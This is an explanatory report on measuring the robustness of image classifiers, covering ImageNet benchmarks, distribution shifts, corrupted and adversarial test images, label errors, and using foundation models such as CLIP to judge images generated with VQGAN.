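# Using foundation models as a reference for testing the robustness of image classifiers

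## Image classifiers, test sets and foundation models

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks that learned the task from labelled examples. Researchers usually test a classifier by counting its correct answers on images that were not in its training data. This count predicts accuracy well on similar images, but may predict it poorly in actual use, where fog, odd angles and unfamiliar cameras can change the images. Robustness is how well a classifier's accuracy holds up when images change in ways that would not confuse a person.

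One way to measure robustness is to compare the classifier with foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, usually from the web, and usable for many tasks. They replace the person who would otherwise have to label each new image.

### What a test score measures

A classifier takes an image as an array of pixel values, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes the network as a function f that turns an image x into K scores, one for each class.

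The standard test for such a program is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in an annual recognition competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the classification task. They chose 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, and gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then checked what the photographs showed. Each image has a single label, which counts as the right answer even if the photograph also shows other things.

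The 2012 edition has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. Researchers often report results on the validation images instead, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the classifier's highest-scoring class matches the label. A classifier that gets 38,000 of the 50,000 validation images right has a top-1 accuracy of 76%. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. From here on, "accuracy" means top-1 accuracy unless otherwise specified, and "standard accuracy" means a model's accuracy on the original, unchanged test images.

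The 76% is an estimate of the probability that the classifier's answer matches the label. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write this probability as P(f(x) = y), where f(x) here stands for the classifier's answer, y for the label, and the pair (x, y) is drawn from a distribution D. Both the training and the test images come from D, which has a particular mix of subjects, cameras, websites and labelling habits. If the 50,000 test images are independent draws from D, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50,000), or about 0.2 percentage points.

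The estimate also holds up when many classifiers share one test set. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if researchers choose k models independently of the n test images, every measured score lies within an error on the order of √(log k / n) of the true one. For a thousand models and 50,000 images that expression comes to roughly one percentage point. (Choosing models by their test scores weakens the guarantee, which is a separate problem.)

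Both calculations apply only to D. Neither bounds the classifier's accuracy on images from another source, and adding more test images would not change this.

### A wildlife classifier on new cameras

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is later used on. Ecologists encounter this whenever they install a new camera trap, a fixed camera triggered by heat or movement, and want to classify its photographs with a model trained on photographs from existing cameras.

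*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts of this practical sort. One of them contains 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 cameras in several countries. The classifier has to give each photograph one of 182 labels, including "empty", because about a third of the photographs contain no animal. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, on photographs from 243 of the cameras. They then tested it separately on photographs that the same cameras took on other days and on photographs from 48 cameras that were not used in training.

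Their main measure was macro F1. The F1 score of a class combines the share of that species' animals that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names the species. Macro F1 is the plain average over classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 on the familiar cameras to 31.0 on the new ones. Average accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

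The classifier's loss of accuracy on new cameras depended on which cameras were used. It lost four points on the first group, but Koh and colleagues had also set aside another 32 new cameras for tuning the model. On those, its average accuracy was only 62.7%, about twenty points below the 82.5% it reached on tuning images from familiar cameras. They attribute the difference between the two groups of new cameras partly to varying proportions of empty photographs.

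Cameras differ in lighting, angle, colour, background, vegetation and which animals walk past. Koh and colleagues suspect that the network learned to associate particular species with particular places. They note that a person adapts to a new camera without much trouble, which is why the drop counts as a failure of robustness. Harder pictures probably don't explain the drop, because the cameras were divided at random and the two groups should be about equally hard, but the study did not confirm this by also training a model on the new cameras.

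Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are images of a kind that the training data does not contain. Whether an image is OOD therefore depends on the training set. Photographs from the 48 cameras are OOD for this classifier but would not be for one trained on them.

### Corrupted copies, new collections and adversarial changes

The cheapest way to test robustness without taking new photographs is to corrupt images that already have labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. To put easy and hard corruptions on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, and average the 15 ratios. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%,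 so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, compared with just over half as many on clean images (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%).

Each corrupted image keeps the label of its original, on the assumption that the corruption doesn't change what the image shows. This assumption fails when the corruption is severe enough. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses ImageNet-C to study how to steer the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity level 5 because the damage often hides the object completely.

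Collecting new images avoids that problem, but the images must be labelled. ImageNetV2 closely follows the procedure that produced ImageNet, so its images differ from the originals as little as newly collected images can. ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R of artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons. Existing models can perform very poorly on new collections like these. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) summarises a comparison in which a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on seven such datasets as on the ImageNet validation set. The paper also reports that techniques which help on artificially altered images often fail to give consistent gains on newly collected ones. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well on sketches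 or on photographs from a different camera.

ImageNet-C and the new collections are fixed benchmarks, which are published sets of test images and labels that stay the same for every classifier and every evaluation. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, computed to make one particular classifier fail.

The computation uses the same machinery as training. A network's loss is a number that grows as its scores move away from the correct label. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, and then changes the weights so that the loss falls. An attack leaves the weights alone. It computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and changes them so that the loss rises. In the formulation that Modas gives, the attacker looks for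 the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, y the correct label, and ε a limit on the size of the change. The limit does the work that human labellers do for a new collection: if ε is small enough, the picture must still show what it showed before. The result is a worst case within that limit, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their own benchmark as a measure of average performance over common corruptions. A classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

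### An image without an answer key

All of these tests need correct labels, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the resulting trade-off in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*. Tests that alter existing images have to keep the alterations mild or well understood so that the old labels stay valid, which limits their variety. Tests built from new images can be as varied as their makers like, but people have to label them, which is slow and expensive, and the set is fixed once published.

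A robustness test could use images that differ greatly from the originals and are also generated anew for each classifier. But a program that heavily repaints a photograph of a dog may produce either an unusual dog or a brown smear. A classifier that answers "cat" has made a mistake only if the image still shows a dog. Because a new image has no verified label, someone or something has to judge whether it does.

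Ideally, a person would supply the answers used to judge a classifier. Zhang and colleagues call this ideal judge the oracle, and they treat paid human annotators as the reliable but inefficient option. They substitute a group of foundation models, which they call a surrogate oracle. In this report, a "reference model" is any foundation model, or vote among several models, whose answers are used to judge a classifier. The "model under test" is the classifier being judged.

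### How CLIP names what is in a picture

The most common foundation model in this role is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and its text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Because the vectors have the same length, they can be compared to measure how well any picture fits any caption.

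Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one matching text and 32,767 mismatched ones. Training moved the vectors of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

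None of this involves a list of classes. The list comes in only when someone wants to use CLIP as a classifier:

1. Write a short text, or prompt, for each class. Zhang and colleagues use the pattern "an image of {class}", so the prompts might be "an image of dog", "an image of cat" and "an image of crane".
2. Run each prompt through the text encoder to get one vector per class.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder to get its vector.
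4. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each text vector, and choose the class whose text is closest.

To turn the similarities into probabilities, CLIP multiplies them by a learned factor and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With a factor of 100, the highest value that training allowed, similarities of 0.28 for dog, 0.21 for cat and 0.15 for crane give "dog" a probability of about 99.9%, so small differences in angle can produce very confident answers.

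This procedure, called zero-shot classification, assigns an image to one of several named classes without any training on labelled examples for that task. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet this way, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all of ImageNet's labelled examples.

The wording of the prompts affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, and the word "crane" alone does not give the text encoder enough information to distinguish them. Replacing bare class names with "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 prompts added another 3.5.

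CLIP is appealing as a reference mostly because of how it behaves under distribution shift. On the seven newly collected datasets, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images. They had high effective robustness, meaning accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts. Radford and colleagues then fitted a new classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder, using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. They could not say with confidence why this happens. Possible explanations are the size and variety of the pretraining data, the use of language, and the absence of any ImageNet training.

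Still, an accuracy of 76.2% means that CLIP disagreed with the ImageNet label on almost one image in four. Its zero-shot answers were also weak on specialised tasks such as classifying satellite images, recognising German traffic signs, finding tumours in lymph node tissue and even counting objects. Anyone who uses CLIP as a judge has to consider whether it performs well on the kind of image being judged.

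### Where a foundation model can enter a test

The most direct use of a reference model is to check labels. After a photograph of a dog is altered, for example, the reference model classifies the result. If it still classifies the image as a dog, the image stays in the test with its original label. Otherwise, the image is removed. Zhang and colleagues build their method around this check. Their score, Foundation Model-oriented Robustness (FMR), is a classifier's accuracy on the altered images divided by its standard accuracy.

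Pretrained models can also make the test images. The programs that do this are generative models, of which a few types recur in this field:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones, with each trained against the other.
- VQGAN compresses an image into a grid of entries from a learned codebook and decodes the grid back into pixels, so that small changes to the compressed form alter the whole picture in a coherent way.
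- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new one by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many steps, often under the guidance of a text prompt.

Finally, a reference model can supply answers for real photographs that nobody has labelled, such as a month of pictures from a new camera trap. The tester runs the classifier and the reference model on the photographs and records the agreement rate, the share on which they give the same answer. This requires no image generation, and the photographs come from the place where the classifier will be used. But if the two models agree on 90% of the photographs, the tester can't tell which one was wrong about the other 10%, and both may be wrong about some of the 90%, for example by labelling the same rock a peccary.

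## What fixed benchmark scores miss

A classifier that scores 76% on ImageNet often does worse on the photographs it is used on. There are three main explanations. Researchers may have inflated the scores by choosing models on the same test images for years. The test images may cover a narrower range than the world does. Or many of the labels may be wrong or arbitrary, in which case the score was never an accurate measure. The first problem calls for new images of the same kind, the second for more varied images, and the third for better labels. For ImageNet, the evidence for inflated scores is weak and the evidence for a narrow test set is strong. Wrong labels badly distort some comparisons between models but barely affect others.

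### Repeated selection on one test set

Zhang and colleagues generate new images partly because of the risk of overfitting to test sets. They argue, citing two textbooks, that if researchers keep ranking methods on the same fixed images, the top method may simply fit those images exceptionally well.

If a hundred models all have a true accuracy of 76%, and the standard error is about 0.2 points, the highest score among them will be around 76.5%. A researcher who keeps that model and publishes its score has gained half a point by chance. If thousands of researchers do this for a decade, published scores could drift well away from the models' true accuracy.

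To find out whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets that nobody had tuned a model on. They did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, an older collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. If S is the old test set, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ is the new one, drawn from D′, then the change in a model's error rate splits into three parts:

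err(S) − err(S′) = [err(S) − err(D)] + [err(D) − err(D′)] + [err(D′) − err(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on S has inflated the model's score. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images differ systematically from the old ones. The third is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point either way for 10,000 images.

To keep the distribution gap small, Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10 they drew 2,000 images from the same source collection, and two graduate students on the team replaced the original paid student labellers. For ImageNet they collected candidates from Flickr with upload dates similar to those of the original images. They showed these in grids of 48 to Mechanical Turk workers, who selected every image that showed a given class. At least ten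 people saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained images from the original validation set, so the team could measure selection frequencies for old and new images together. They picked ten new images per class whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. These 10,000 images are the main version of ImageNetV2.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, as a selection of them shows:

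| Test set | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
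| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |

A straight line summarises the relationship well. For ImageNet it is

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

and for CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69. Ten points gained on the old ImageNet images therefore came with about eleven on the new ones.

Later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. If the field had been overfitting, those gains should have shrunk or vanished, because the later models' designers had more rounds of selection behind them. Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Researchers may notice a new model only when it clearly beats the previous best, which limits how much they can learn about the test images. The models they try may also be too similar for selection to do much harm. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.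 It also could not rule out that the old scores were inflated by roughly the same amount for every model, since that would lower all the new scores without changing the ranking.

This counts against Zhang and colleagues' strong form of the overfitting argument. They cite the same experiment, but only as evidence that benchmarks lack diversity. ImageNet is a large test set, though, and selecting by scores on a small set can mislead. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tuned several methods for correcting classifiers that rely on misleading cues. It chose settings by average accuracy over groups of validation images, and some of the groups were very small. Validation scores were consistently well above test scores. On one dataset of celebrity faces, the setting with the best validation score did worse on the test images than another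 setting that had been tried.

### Why the rebuilt ImageNet was harder

If overfitting did not cause the drop of 11 to 14 points, the new images must differ from the old ones. Recht and colleagues tested how much the choice of images matters by assembling two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. For one they took only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and average accuracy fell by 3.2 points. For the other they took the ten most frequently selected images of each class, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Accuracy on the matched version had fallen by 11.8 points, so the results on the three sets span about 14 points, even though all three contain Flickr photographs that the team had reviewed for wrong labels. The accuracy gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks that came after AlexNet is roughly the same size.

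Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per image, selection frequency is a noisy measurement. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with two-headed ones by flipping each coin ten times and keeping the fair coins that land heads every time. The two sets then have the same record, but the fair coins will go back to landing heads half the time. Most Flickr candidates were poorer examples of their class than ImageNet's images, which an earlier team had already filtered. A candidate whose measured selection frequency matched an ImageNet image's had therefore probably been measured above its true frequency.

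Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although Recht's team had measured ImageNetV2's as slightly higher. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom's team estimates that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained.

Images with several objects may also account for part of the drop. If a photograph shows a desk, a keyboard and a mouse but is labelled "mouse", a classifier that answers "desk" gets no credit. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) examined 315 models, letting each give as many answers as the image has valid labels, and reports that this substantially narrows the difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. It also cites an earlier estimate that 30.0% of ImageNet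 images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label. On those figures, the extra multi-label images could lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points, so any further effect would have to come from ImageNetV2's multi-label images being harder to score on. This explanation also overlaps with Engstrom's, because workers may be less likely to select a cluttered image, so the two effects can't simply be added together.

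*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. This result is somewhat at odds with the lower selection frequencies, but it suggests that much of the added difficulty affects only the models.

A change in difficulty can also produce the straight line. Recht and colleagues show this with a small mathematical model, which they offer as an illustration and not as the true cause. Every image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Averaging over all the images gives

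accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides turns accuracy into a linear function of skill. The same holds for the second test set, with its own μ and σ, so on this stretched scale each accuracy is a linear function of the other.

For example, if σ is 1 for both sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, a classifier with 76% accuracy on the old images falls to about 64%, and one with 90% falls to about 82%. The better classifier loses less accuracy from the same increase in difficulty. Harder images alone would therefore produce a slope above 1. This makes the slope a little weaker as evidence against overfitting, since the effect could mask a mild inflation of the top scores.

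### Effective and relative robustness

Because of the linear trend, ranking models by their accuracy on shifted images mostly reflects how well they do on the standard test. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model would rank higher, even though its accuracy fell by 14 points and the first model's fell by only 5.

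Their solution is to ask how a model compares with others of the same standard accuracy. They fit a trend β to models trained in the usual way, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy x. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond that:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

A model can score well on this measure while getting worse at everything, if its standard accuracy falls faster than its shifted accuracy. They therefore add a second measure for interventions, meaning any change to a model or its training that is supposed to make it more robust:

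relative robustness = shifted accuracy with the intervention − shifted accuracy of the same model without it

The table below applies both to invented results, with the ImageNetV2 line from above as β. (Taori and colleagues fit their own line on logit-scaled axes, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%.)

| Model | Standard accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Expected from the line (%) | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
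|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 0.0 | n/a |
| Longer training | 80.0 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 0.0 | +4.4 |
| Adversarial training | 70.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | +2.5 | −4.2 |
| More varied training data | 77.0 | 67.0 | 65.3 | +1.7 | +2.8 |

Longer training makes this model more accurate on shifted images, but only by as much as its standard accuracy predicts. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to fool it, lowers its accuracy on shifted images, though that accuracy is still higher than its standard accuracy predicts. Only training on more varied data improves both the model's accuracy on shifted images and the amount by which it exceeds the prediction.

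Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They call a shift natural if its test images are unmodified and synthetic if they are altered versions of existing images. On natural shifts, standard accuracy predicted accuracy under the shift very well. Among the 78 models with no special robustness training, it explained practically all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in a variety of scenes. The fit was looser on a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly (r² = 0.83). Others call this pattern "accuracy on the line". *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, explains that the pattern is useful because, if the line fits well, a model's accuracy under the shift can be predicted from its standard accuracy.

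Hardly any intervention raised a model's accuracy on new collections of images above what its accuracy on the original test set predicted. The main exception was training on much more data, but this didn't always help. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images collected by Google had −0.2. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

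These results date from 2020. Training data still appears to matter most, but CLIP's results on some of the same test sets show that the gains can be far larger than this testbed suggested.

### Why synthetic gains often failed to carry over

Many of the interventions in the testbed had already improved accuracy on synthetic tests, either on corrupted images of the ImageNet-C type or under adversarial attack. Taori and colleagues checked whether models with high effective robustness on those tests also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

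Researchers usually reported gains in accuracy on a robustness test without subtracting the part that came from better standard accuracy. Some of the reported gains therefore reflected higher standard accuracy rather than greater robustness.

Corruptions also differ from natural shifts. A corruption is a well-defined operation on pixels, and a network can learn to tolerate it without learning anything about unusual scenes. Real collections differ in composition, lighting and the kinds of object they contain, and nobody can write those differences as a formula. Among the corruptions, brightness changes and Gaussian blur had higher correlations with performance on new collections, but training on either did not make models substantially more robust to those collections. The correlation probably reflects a factor that affects both results.

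Synthetic training does help when the natural shift resembles it. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, where the differences are small, as they are in adversarial training. Their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so the ordinary models remained more accurate on those frames. Results were better on ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions, where combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that train on heavily altered images, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 there and also gained 5.7 points of relative robustness. Synthetic training can therefore improve robustness to natural shifts, but an average over many corruptions is a poor guide to how a model will do on a shift that nobody designed.

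### Where standard accuracy stops being a guide

The linear relationship between accuracies on two test sets holds for particular pairs and is not guaranteed for others. It fails on ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on this set. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Selecting images that one model got wrong produced a test that is very hard for that model and weaker ones, but on which later models improve quickly. Any method that builds its test images around a particular classifier's mistakes runs the same risk.

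Averages can also hide a group of images on which a classifier fails. Waterbirds is a test dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background usually predicts the type of bird. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training gave an accuracy of only 57.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. Rebalancing the training data raised this to 80.8%, and to 85.8% when the true groups were known. These failures would barely lower the average score on a test set with the same mix of backgrounds as the training data. According to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), researchers have found similar shortcuts in image textures, background artefacts and medical data.

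The WILDS camera-trap data is closer to practical use. Accuracy fell by such different amounts on the two groups of new cameras that an ecologist who knew the standard accuracy and the drop on the first group would still have badly misjudged the accuracy on the second.

Taori and colleagues also mention examples from medicine, though only briefly and without figures. They quote the warning that "an accuracy assessment from a lab goes only so far" from a report on an attempt to deploy a network that detects diabetes from retinal images. They also cite work in which chest X-ray classifiers were brittle even without any known confounder. ImageNet has gaps too, including poor coverage of many parts of the world.

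Some evidence does support relying on benchmark scores. Recht and colleagues describe a study by Kornblith and others that trained ImageNet models further on other image datasets. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on the new datasets, again in a roughly linear relationship. An ImageNet ranking may therefore be a good guide for a team that can retrain a model on labelled images from its own cameras instead of having to use it as it is.

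### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct, but many ImageNet labels are wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the entire validation set. The annotators drew a box around each object that stands out at first sight and could give an image several labels. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. A third of the images should have more than one label.

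These error rates also depend on who checks the labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with an earlier relabelling called ReaL. By ReaL's labels, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong, and the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Images with several objects may have no single correct label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for 650 of 2,156 such images, most annotators chose a different main object from the one in ImageNet's label.

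Correcting the labels barely changes the scores of the best conventional classifiers. Leaving out the images with no valid class, EVA-02, the strongest model that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. The scores are this close even though about 8.6% of the old labels for those images name something that is not there. A classifier that always named an object in the picture could match at most 91.4% of the old labels, and fewer if it sometimes picked a different valid object. EVA-02 came within 0.1 percentage points of that limit while still making many mistakes, so some of its answers that matched the old labels must have been wrong.

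*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) confirms this in an earlier relabelling of 625 classes. EVA-02 matched the old label on 90.1% of images, but matched both the old and new labels on only 84.4%. So on nearly 6% of images, it gave an ImageNet label that the annotators disagreed with. It had presumably learned ImageNet's labelling patterns from the training images. Recht's experiment was not designed to detect this kind of fitting to the benchmark, because the same patterns may also raise scores on a test set built by the same procedure.

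Models that learned less from ImageNet's labels gain more when those labels are corrected. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can describe images, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, which nearly halved its gap to EVA-02. Kisel and colleagues found that the top two models kept their places, while EfficientNetV2, a conventional network, fell from third to fifth and SigLIP 2, a large image–text model, rose from fourth to third. However, the annotators saw suggestions from an image–text model while labelling, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced some decisions. Any such influence would favour models of that type.

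Bad labels can also make a classifier look weaker than it is. Strong data augmentation, which trains a network on heavily altered copies of its images, seems to harm certain classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), the 50 most affected classes lost 5% accuracy on the original labels, but only 1% when any valid label counted as correct.

Label errors also affect estimates of robustness, because test sets that reuse ImageNet's classes contain errors too. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. They took images on which GPT-5.4 and an image–text model agree, and measured how often the agreed answer contradicts the label. This happened 11.2% of the time on ImageNetV2, compared with 4.7% on ImageNet with corrected labels. They attribute the difference to wrong labels, which is justified only if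 the two models are as reliable on the new images as on the old. That is doubtful for deliberately difficult test sets.

Guo shows how much correcting labels can change a result. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a CLIP model misclassifies however they are cropped. On this dataset, 22 image–text models had an average effective robustness of −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with corrected labels. But for about half of the images, two vision–language models made the corrections, choosing among candidate labels that came partly from an image–text model. On the half that people relabelled, the average rose only from −12.5 to −8.4. The change of sign may therefore have occurred partly because the models that corrected the labels resemble the models being tested.

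A test built from images that classifiers get wrong will collect mislabelled images as well as hard ones. Guo ran 66 conventional classifiers on the ImageNet validation set and examined the 1,892 images that all of them missed. Of those for which the new annotations gave a clear result, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a benchmark builder would want. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI agents ran the experiments under Guo's direction, but the pattern also appears with ReaL's labels (69%) and on ImageNetV2 (67%).

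Such a collection is easier after cleaning but still hard. Guo started with the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified and kept the 444 that show only the labelled class according to both relabellings. A separate group of 36 models scored 44% on these images, compared with 22% before the cleaning.

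## Generating test images against the model under test

When a program generates images to defeat a classifier, many of them can have wrong labels, as in Guo's collection of missed photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore alter each photograph in small steps meant to raise the classifier's loss, and check the label again after every step.

### Three requirements

Zhang and colleagues want a robustness test to meet three requirements:

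- The labels stay true, so an altered image shows the same class as the original.
- The images expose faults in the classifier.
- The test set changes from one classifier to the next, preferably because the program uses the classifier itself to make the images.

They treat the first as the most important, and write that they know of no other test that meets all three. An ordinary adversarial attack arguably does, though. Its pixel changes are small enough to leave the correct label unchanged, it causes mistakes, and it computes a new change for each classifier. But it lacks variety, because the attacked photograph looks like the original. Elsewhere in the paper they ask for images that differ substantially from the existing ones, and this unlisted fourth requirement separates their method from the older attacks.

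### The optimisation problem

In their notation, x is a photograph, y is its label, and θ(x) is the answer of the model under test. The program looks for an altered image x̂ that solves

maximise α(x̂, z), subject to x̂ = g(x, b), b < B and h(x̂) = y

The other symbols have these meanings:

- g is the image generator, which starts from x and uses an amount of computation b.
- B is the budget, the most computation that the program may spend on one image. In practice it is a number of steps.
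- z is the goal of the alteration, and α is a score for how well x̂ meets that goal. Zhang and colleagues use the classification loss l(θ(x̂), y) as the goal, so maximising α means maximising the loss of the model under test.
- h is the reference model, and h(x̂) is its answer for the altered image.

The attack that Modas describes also maximises the classifier's loss, but it limits how much the pixels may change. Here the condition h(x̂) = y replaces that limit, so the image may change in colour, texture and even shape as long as the reference model still predicts the right class. The budget adds a looser limit. Without it, the search could end at an image that has a very high loss but little to do with the original photograph.

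The formulation leaves the choice of g and h open. The generator could rotate images or add noise, and paid annotators could replace the reference model. Zhang and colleagues use VQGAN as the generator and either CLIP or a vote among several models as the reference.

### How VQGAN turns a gradient into a new picture

*Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) introduced VQGAN. Its encoder E turns a picture into a grid of vectors, a quantisation step q replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, and a decoder G produces the reconstructed picture:

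x̂ = G(q(E(x)))

Zhang and colleagues resize ImageNet photographs to 224 × 224 pixels. Judging by its file name, their copy of VQGAN shrinks each side by a factor of 16 and has 16,384 codebook entries. A photograph then becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 entries.

One part of VQGAN's training loss keeps the reconstruction perceptually close to the original, and another pulls the encoder's vectors and the codebook entries towards each other. A discriminator also penalises patches of the output that it can distinguish from real ones. This probably explains why changing the code tends to produce a different texture or colour, whereas changing the pixels would produce speckle.

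Quantisation obstructs any search that follows gradients. Suppose a codebook has the entries (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the encoder produces the vector (0.48, 0.10), which is nearest to (0, 0). Moving the vector to (0.49, 0.10) doesn't change the selected entry, so the gradient there is zero. Moving it to (0.52, 0.10) switches the entry to (1, 0), and part of the picture changes abruptly.

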